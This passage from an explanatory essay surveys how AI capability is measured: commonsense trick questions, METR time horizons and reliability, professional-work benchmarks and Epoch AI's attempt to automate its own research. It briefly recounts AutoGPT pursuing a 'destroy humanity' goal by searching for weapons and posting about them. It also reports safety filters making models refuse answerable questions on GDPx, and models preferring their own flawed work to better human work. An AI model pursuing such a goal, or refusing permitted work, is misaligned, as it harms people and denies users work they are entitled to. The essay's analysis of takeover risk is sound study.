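where *p* is the probability that the model gives each answer. A positive score favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close.

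A model that understood the need to bring the car would have a negative score at every distance. None of the seven behaved like this in the sense that matters, because distance changed their scores for the car wash in almost the same way as for the coffee shop. The need for the car only lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount:

*s*(car wash) ≈ *s*(coffee shop) + δ,

where δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, depending on the model. In six models this wasn't enough to overcome the preference for walking short distances. They switched to driving only when the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

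The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance. It got the right answer because its preference for walking was weak. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, its score was only +0.9, so a shift of −2.5 took it to −1.6, or odds of about five to one for driving. In Wunderlich's test, which used different wording and a different format, it was right in only one run out of ten.

An earlier version of the study reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal, a range that R&D World repeated. Li and colleagues now say that this range depends on how they altered the prompt. Replacing each phrase with one that contradicts it gives 8.7 to 38, but neutral replacements give 1.2 to 19. They therefore treat the comparison as qualitative and rely on the curves.

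### Common sense and caution

A model can also get the car-wash question right by favouring driving in general. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a small edit. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removes the need for the more laborious option. To measure how well a model tells the two situations apart, they subtract the rate at which it chooses that option when it is unnecessary from the rate at which it does so when it is necessary.

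| | Laborious option when necessary | Laborious option when unnecessary | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on the first kind of question but was too cautious on 18% of the others. Nine of the ten models in the study did worse than the human raters, some only slightly. The human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which most raters agreed.

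Models did worst on questions like the original, where an object has to be present at the destination. When the laborious option was necessary, they chose it in 73% of these cases, compared with 92 to 100% for other kinds of hidden requirement. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time.

Models also averaged only 40% accuracy on questions with a hidden physical requirement in *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers. The proposed explanation is that models fall back on the answer that is right in most similar-sounding situations. They know that a car has to be at the car wash but fail to use that knowledge.

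In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found more evidence for this. They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, and added numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. To pass, a model had to identify the problem and decline to make a plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time. Some models pointed out the problem but made a plan anyway. Models could often supply the relevant facts when asked about them without the misleading task.

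The 54.8% doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already made a strong model fail. A model can also do better on a test made up entirely of traps by being suspicious of every question. Wu and colleagues report that simple changes to the prompt greatly improve the results. But Li and colleagues tried three such prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly helped a model tell the paired questions in their test apart. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering made it more cautious where caution was unnecessary.

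The two tests also rank models very differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best score of the ten models on Li and colleagues' pairs, but it passed only 14.4% of Wu and colleagues' traps and came tenth out of twelve. Choosing between two reasonable options is apparently quite different from telling a user that the request makes no sense. Although both tests involve common sense, neither is a reliable measure of a model's common sense overall.

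### Which failures have gone

It is tempting to say that AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't work out how to get a car washed. However, the proofs came from internal models in the autumn of 2026, and the failures came from older public models. A fair comparison has to use the same model for both kinds of task. Here are two of Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Pro from the first half of 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro from that November:

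| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition (out of 15) | 13.2 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles | 41% | 75% | 64% |
| Car-wash question | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 71.5% |
| ClockBench, reading clocks | 18.9% | 28.9% | 90.7% |

Morris and colleagues used the mathematics and puzzle scores to illustrate their jaggedness index. Each ARC-AGI puzzle gives a few examples of coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. These puzzles were a well-known weakness of language models. Gemini 3 Pro largely overcame it, and also got the car-wash question right every time. It can't have memorised the answer from the viral posts, because Google released it three months before they appeared. Later models could have, and Li and colleagues warn that this may inflate those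 models' scores.

SimpleBench is another set of questions that people find easy and models find hard. In the scores Epoch AI collected, GPT-4 Turbo got 25% and a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro got 62%. A small group of people averaged about 84%. By the middle of 2025, models had therefore closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and people.

Models' trouble with reading clocks has lasted longer. ClockBench has 180 specially drawn clock faces and 720 questions about them, and its human baseline comes from just five people. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that when ClockBench launched in 2025, the best model scored 13.3% and the people scored 89.1%. By 2026, the AI Index put the top model at 50.1% and people at 90.1%. This is rapid progress, but the top model still got about half the answers wrong. The failure is odd in a system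 that can do graduate-level physics, but like the mistake about decimals, it is a gap in book smarts. The main difficulty seems to be seeing where the hands are.

Extended reasoning had greatly improved models' results in mathematics, but it didn't necessarily help them tell the time. On an older leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the chat version of GPT-5 scored 32.8%, while the version that reasons longest before answering scored 11.1%. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its standard version and 14.4% in its "thinking" version.

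## Long tasks done without help

Exam questions are short. Even an Olympiad problem takes a strong student an hour or two, and all the facts are on the page. A programmer who has to find out why a website keeps crashing might spend two days trying one fix after another, with nobody to tell her whether she is getting closer.

In the spring of 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI published GPT-4's exam scores, hobbyists began trying to get the model to do this kind of work. Their best-known program, AutoGPT, asked GPT-4 to break a user's goal into steps, carried out each step and fed the result back to the model. One user told it to destroy humanity, and it searched the web for powerful weapons and posted about them on Twitter. With more ordinary goals, it tended to repeat itself or lose track of what it had done. Sceptics of AI takeover could fairly point out that a model able to pass the bar exam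 couldn't complete a task that would take a person an afternoon.

That objection is now outdated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can finish by itself. Lee reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that GPT-4 could finish tasks of about four minutes. In November 2026, METR estimated that the best public models could finish tasks of up to 27 hours.

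### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

METR starts by timing people, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

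Models then attempt the same tasks as agents, several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so a plot of success against task length slopes downward. METR fits a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S, to these results. It uses the logarithm of the human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from ten to twenty. The curve is

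*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the task's length. METR chooses *h* and *β* to fit each model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other number, *β*, controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Fitting the curve to those two points gives a *β* of about 0.82. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

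A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts only work that nobody could easily split up, so a model can't reach a thousand hours by solving a thousand one-hour problems. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

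METR's tasks are a lot like exam questions in that they are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can check the result. Unlike exam questions, they require the model to find information in files and error messages, keep track of what it has tried and recover from its own mistakes, which are all parts of practical ability. Practical ability also includes handling vague goals and dealing with other people, which the tasks in the original suite mostly don't require.

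In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differ from real ones. None involved working with or against another agent, few required using a limited resource sparingly, and very few punished mistakes. In real work, an agent that deletes a company's customer records can't simply try again. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace office workers or threaten humanity. That seems too strong. AutoGPT couldn't keep a plan going for an hour, and an agent that can't do that doesn't threaten anyone's job, even if it deals with people tactfully.

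### From an hour to 27 hours

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. When METR introduced the measure, horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, or growing a little over threefold a year (METR, 2026).

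Twenty-seven hours is more than three full working days, but the figure is very uncertain, partly because METR keeps running out of tasks that are hard enough. By May 2026 it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. That set had 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Paying a skilled programmer to spend several days on a test is expensive, and some give up.

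A separate analysis by METR (2026) found that about 80% of the estimates of task length fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 20 hours could easily take 6. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This probably inflates the horizons of the best models.

A few individual tasks can also change the result. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an error range that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks. Opus 4.6 was unusually good at a handful of public machine learning tasks, and because the whole set has only about 230 tasks, those few moved the result by almost five hours.

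The estimated growth rate is much more stable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 62 or 12.

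This makes sense, because an error that doubles the length of every task also doubles every horizon and doesn't change the trend. An error that affects only long tasks could make the growth rate wrong. This could happen if, for example, METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. If horizons double every 3.6 months, though, a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress. Someone worried about an AI takeover should probably care more about the trend than about whether today's horizon is 12 hours or 27.

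### Reliability

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objects to measuring them at a 50% success rate. Few employers, he argues, would keep a programmer who failed at half of her assignments. He thinks reliability has been the models' main problem, and that a graph of 50% success doesn't address it.

One can get from 50% to higher success rates with a simple assumption. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suggested in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that an agent might be equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, much as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in each hour. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

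*p* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

For a model with a 27-hour horizon, this means a 2.5% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Its 80% horizon is 27 hours multiplied by log 0.8 / log 0.5, which is 0.322, or about 8.7 hours. For 99% the multiplier is 0.0145, so the model could be trusted almost completely only on jobs shorter than about 23 minutes, even though it would succeed half the time on a job lasting more than three working days.

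METR publishes 80% horizons, so readers can check the assumption. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the figures for that model, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in the spring of 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR | 80% horizon if failure is equally likely in every hour |
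|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | a little over 1 h | 3 h 50 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 4 h | 5 h 10 min |

METR's figure is lower than Ord's model predicts in all four cases. The language models fail at short tasks more often than they would if their risk of failure were constant, given how well they do at long ones.

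Much of the discrepancy for Opus 4.6 comes from a few silly mistakes. Language models occasionally fail tasks that take a person seconds, and these failures strongly affect the logistic curve, which puts success on very short tasks at almost 100%. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The 50% horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it dropped faster on long tasks. With a 50% horizon of nine hours, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, which is much closer to the fitted value.

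The rest may come from differences between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the remainder. If the chance of success were 50% on every attempt, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. So an agent with a 50% horizon can do some jobs of that length reliably and consistently fails at others, rather than failing at random half the time. An employer can therefore learn which jobs to hand over, but retrying a failed job is less likely to work than it would be if failures were random.

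Estimates of 99% horizons deserve little weight. METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. For Opus 4.5, Ord's model gives about four minutes, while METR's logistic curve, extended to 99%, gives about seven seconds.

People fail at these tasks too. METR's human times come only from successful attempts, and when ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Reliability should also improve if horizons keep growing. On Ord's assumption, a model needs a 50% horizon 69 times as long as a task to be 99% reliable at it. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will go from 50% to 99% reliability on a task in about 22 months. Marcus is right that success half the time isn't competence, but a delay of that length isn't very reassuring to people worried about a takeover.

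### Is length the difficulty?

A time horizon measures difficulty in hours, but some results suggest that models don't fail at long tasks simply because they are long. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent works alone for up to several weeks to rebuild a real program from scratch. Some of the programs have tens of thousands of lines of code. By July 2026 the best model had scored 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's model also worked coherently on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. Both tasks have a clear standard of success, since a rebuilt program must do what the original does and a mathematician can check a proof line by line.

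Length also matters less among short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It mostly does, but it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. This might help explain why 80% horizons stayed between 20 and 27 minutes for much of 2025, as models had reached the task lengths where difficulty starts to rise again.

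OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), based on records of its own researchers' work, estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The kind of task made a much bigger difference than this doubling in length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports that they completed 69% of communication tasks and 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure. Some of these differences may still be due to length, if code for serving models takes longer to write than a training run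 takes to check.

These agents are far short of 27 hours. If the two figures for length lie on a curve like METR's, the agents' 50% horizon was a little over two hours in October 2026. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and says that forecasts based on METR's measure are too high by factors of 33 and 41. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a problem, while a company's own experts already know the code and might be as much as ten times faster. A job that METR would list at ten hours could therefore take an expert at OpenAI one hour.

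That leaves a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. His figure for OpenAI is generous, because he raised the success rate to allow for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. Excusing failures on impossible requests is reasonable, but ambiguous requests are normal in practical work, and a good employee asks what the boss meant. In METR's own tests, agents also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

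For its November report, METR also set tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument needn't take long, so task length is a poor explanation for that failure. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

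Unclear scoring can't be the whole explanation either, because models also fell short of people on a test with a clear score, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement takes people around 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, and that most of this goes on ideas that fail. It let six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each. At the human rate, $10,000 would yield about 4%. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, managed about 1% and 1.5%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains turned out to be random noise. A model can test an idea in algebra just by thinking, but testing an idea about training takes an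 experiment, which requires time and money, and a small gain may be luck.

The models made small improvements more cheaply than people did, but fell behind as the budget grew. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of their ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original. The test was hard because volunteers had already found the easy improvements, and the human costs are rough estimates. Still, the result suggests that feedback helps most when a model already has a fair idea of what to aim for, as in MirrorCode, where the original program supplies the target, whereas the speedrun provides only a time.

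People get around this partly by learning as they go. A researcher who has spent a month on failed experiments usually has a better sense of what to try next. Epoch AI tested whether models do the same by having them play a complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly. In July 2026 it saw little evidence that they improved with practice. One board game is limited evidence, but if the result holds more widely, it would explain why models do so well on long tasks that they can work out from what they already know, and so much worse on tasks that they can only learn to do by trying.

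## Paid work and running a business

An agent that can finish a 27-hour programming task may still produce a report that nobody can use. Since 2025 several groups have built tests from real paid jobs to find out whether an employer or client would accept a model's work. The results seem to contradict each other. By the spring of 2026 the best model on one test matched or beat experienced professionals in most comparisons, but in November 2026 the best model on another test succeeded at only 12% of the tasks. The tests differ in how much of the job somebody else does before the model starts, and in how they score work that is mostly right.

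### What the model starts with

In GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, the model starts with a written request and the relevant files, which are nearly everything it needs. The tasks come from 44 occupations, including law and nursing, and ask for things people make at work, such as legal briefs and slide decks. An average task takes a professional about seven hours. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains that expert graders compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and rate it better, as good or worse.

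The main score is how often graders consider the model's work at least as good as the human professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 led at first with 47.6%, according to *GDPVAL* (2025), an online introduction to the benchmark. That was a little below human level, which is above 50% because ties count towards the score. If two equally good workers tied in 10% of comparisons, each would win another 45% and score 55%. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

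The 83% result may not show that the best model had overtaken professionals at office work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, objects that a GDPval prompt contains every detail the model needs, while in real jobs gathering the context is a large part of the effort. The business site Under30CEO, which reports the objection, adds that human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on part of the test. Sternberg's tests of tacit knowledge had a similar weakness. The person who wrote each GDPval request had already worked out what the client wanted and which files mattered, and this may have been the most practical part of the job.

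The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11 hours. An agent passes a project if human judges decide that a paying client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects at first, and that Claude Fable 5 later passed 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%. The newer models also had better software around them, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the models themselves.

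These projects also come with a brief and files, so missing context can't be the main reason models do so much worse on them than on GDPval. The kind of work probably matters more. A legal brief is text, which is what language models are best at producing. To finish an animation, an agent has to operate specialised software and notice when something looks wrong, and many models struggle with visual tasks as simple as reading a clock face.

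In June 2026 a team led by the University of California, Berkeley, released a much broader test, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), with 1,490 tasks collected from more than 250 professionals in 55 fields. Yiyou Sun said the team wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). The professionals submitted finished projects that had taken them days or weeks. The team rejected anything too small, such as applying a colour filter to a video. Moving a running cheetah from one video into a race in another was acceptable because it takes several connected steps.

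The team also rejected vague goals such as "Design an RPG game with monsters", because a computer can't check whether the result is right. An agent could instead be asked to reproduce an existing game. Excluding vague goals makes the scoring fairer, but it removes some of what makes practical work difficult. A designer who gets a vague request has to decide what the game should be like, and the client may not know either.

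The best combination in the main results, OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5, fully passed 24% of the public tasks. The same combination scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an established test of work in a terminal. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of another agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.7, and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach. Professionals would do about a third of the public tasks mainly in graphical software, but agents often wrote their own scripts instead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a lack of specialist knowledge. Knowing which program people in a trade use, and why, is an example of tacit knowledge.

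AA-Briefcase, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, makes the agent look for the context it needs in thousands of files, such as emails, Slack messages and interview transcripts. Its 91 tasks come from four business projects, each meant to last several weeks. The agent has to produce something like a financial model or a board presentation. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows the agent up to 500 steps per task but doesn't let it use the internet or ask questions. If something is unclear, the agent can only make an assumption and say so when it hands in the work.

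The projects span several weeks in the fictional scenario, but each task is a separate run. For later weeks, the agent may get standard versions of the earlier work in place of its own, so a mistake in the first week can't affect the work in the fourth. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 23 minutes per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

In June 2026, The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks (about three). On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

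GDPx, a test SemiAnalysis released on November 2, 2026, gives an agent up to eight hours in a simulated workplace. In one task, a private equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the facts in roughly 2,000 files, as a junior associate would. The test covers eleven fields, weighted equally.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%, according to the Turkish technology site Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Opus 5.5 therefore averaged 14.7% (12 × 11/9) across the other nine fields.

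Safety filters caused some of the failures by making models refuse questions they may have been able to answer. The filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and GPT-6 Astra would have come first without those three fields. But filters don't explain the zeros in law and finance.

### Almost right

Suppose an assistant has to prepare a board presentation that meets 20 requirements, such as correct sales figures and a forecast that uses the latest prices. The assistant has a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others. With partial credit, its average score is 90%. With all-or-nothing scoring, where one missed requirement means failure, its chance of passing is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In general, if there are *n* requirements and the chance of meeting each is *q*, the average partial credit is *q* and the pass rate is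 *q*^*n*.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average partial credit | Presentations with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% |

All-or-nothing scoring can hide progress for a long time and then make it look sudden. An assistant that goes from meeting 80% of requirements to meeting 90% halves its mistakes but still fails nearly nine tasks in ten. The last improvement in the table, from 95% to 99%, more than doubles the pass rate. Models that score 3% on AA-Briefcase could therefore be either hopeless or fairly close to competent, and readers need the partial scores to tell which.

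Real mistakes aren't independent, however. On the easiest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, Codex with GPT-5.5 fully passed 38.1% and had an average score of 64.7% with partial credit. If every task were made up of independent requirements, each met 64.7% of the time, a 38.1% pass rate would imply only about two requirements per task. Real tasks have more than that, so the agent must be getting some entirely right and making many mistakes on others. The tasks it failed must have earned about 43% on average ((64.7 − 38.1)/61.9). On the hardest group, it passed no tasks and had an average score of 11.2%.

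Some tests mix the two kinds of scoring. Many tasks in Agents' Last Exam have a condition that the agent must meet before anything else counts. For instance, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the finished part would have been. Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench, where agents carry out office routines across apps such as Gmail and Salesforce, gives credit for each objective completed, but none if the agent does something forbidden. This seems sensible, since partial credit would overstate the work of an assistant who updates 50 customer records correctly and then deletes the rest.

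A test can also be made stricter by repeating each question and requiring every answer to be correct. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet test correctly on all five attempts. One question was how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. If every question were equally hard, the model would have a 91% chance of answering any one correctly on a single attempt, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. If it always got the same questions right and the rest wrong, its accuracy would be 62.5% regardless of the number of attempts.

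Companies can report whichever kind of score suits them. In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam.

Whether partial credit is fair depends on who has to fix the mistakes. A programmer who gets a nearly working program can run it, see what breaks and fix it, which may save a lot of time. A lawyer who gets a contract with one wrong clause out of 40, and doesn't know which one, has to check all 40. The strongest models' mistakes on AA-Briefcase are mostly like that wrong clause, hard to find without checking everything. An agent acting against people's wishes would also have to find its own mistakes, so all-or-nothing scoring arguably better reflects what matters in a takeover, at least for plans that allow only one attempt.

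### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In February, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job, and AI failed all of his tasks. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its everyday work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The graders used the standards Epoch expects of its own employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

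Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier criteria. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

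In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models. It set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. A careful researcher would probably notice so many blanks and raise the limit, but GPT-6 Astra treated them as a key finding about what the other models could do. In another task, Epoch's designer made a simple chart. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics to copy, but it put so much information into its graph that the point was hard to see.

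Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in the November round, which included newer models, met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings.

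The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. This may be the most serious fault, because it makes the others harder to correct. An agent that prefers its own cluttered graph to the designer's simple one has no reason to try again, and more time won't help much. A model can use a proof checker to find out whether its proof works, but it has no similar tool for deciding which of ten findings belongs in the first paragraph.

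The result makes models look slightly less capable than they are, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task before publishing the October results, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing mastered tasks, models could take over most of its work without ever passing a task that is still in the test.

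### The missing human scores

A low score doesn't by itself show a level gap, because people might do badly too.

| Test | Best result | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 83% (GPT-5.4) | A professional's work on the same task |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | The work of a paid freelancer |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24% (GPT-5.5 in Codex) | None in the main results |
| AA-Briefcase | 3% (Claude Fable 5) | None, as it ranks models against each other |
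| GDPx | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5) | None reported |
| Epoch AI's own work | No tasks passed, 82% of criteria met (Claude Fable 5.2) | The standard Epoch expects of employees |

A person who met each of 20 requirements 95% of the time would be a good employee by most standards, but would deliver perfect work only 36% of the time. The 3% score on AA-Briefcase would therefore mean something very different if humans scored 36% than if they scored 90%. Artificial Analysis's main measure doesn't help with this either. It is an Elo rating, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into points. In September 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* listed Fable 5.1 at 1,662 and GPT-6 Astra at 1,562. By the usual Elo formula, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) is 0.64, but a manager might still reject both models' work.

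Each project in Agents' Last Exam has been finished by one expert, so the tasks are possible, but that expert had days or weeks and the agents had five hours. Another expert might have failed within that limit, or chosen a different solution that the scoring program wouldn't accept. But only 3.8% of the agents' runs reached the time limit, so lack of time doesn't explain most of the failures.

The zeros in law on GDPx are the hardest result to interpret. The models may be much worse than lawyers, the tasks may be so demanding that few lawyers could do them in eight hours, or the scoring may be faulty. Having a few lawyers attempt the same tasks would largely show which explanation is right, but it would be expensive, which is presumably why so few tests include such a comparison.

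The Remote Labor Index provides clearer evidence of a level gap. Freelancers could hardly make a living if clients accepted only 16% of their work, even though a second freelancer wouldn't match the first every time. Epoch's trial also suggests a gap, although Epoch's employees have an advantage over any newcomer, human or not, because they know the organisation's habits and readers. GDPval suggests the opposite. The best models of 2026 therefore seem to be ahead of professionals at producing a document from complete instructions, but well behind them at work that requires specialised software or the judgement to choose what matters.

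### A simulated shop

All of these tests end when the agent hands in its work, but someone running a business has to deal with the results of earlier decisions for weeks or months. In February 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, introduced Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, fill the machine and set prices. The simulated customers buy less when prices rise, and demand also depends on the weather and the day of the week. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

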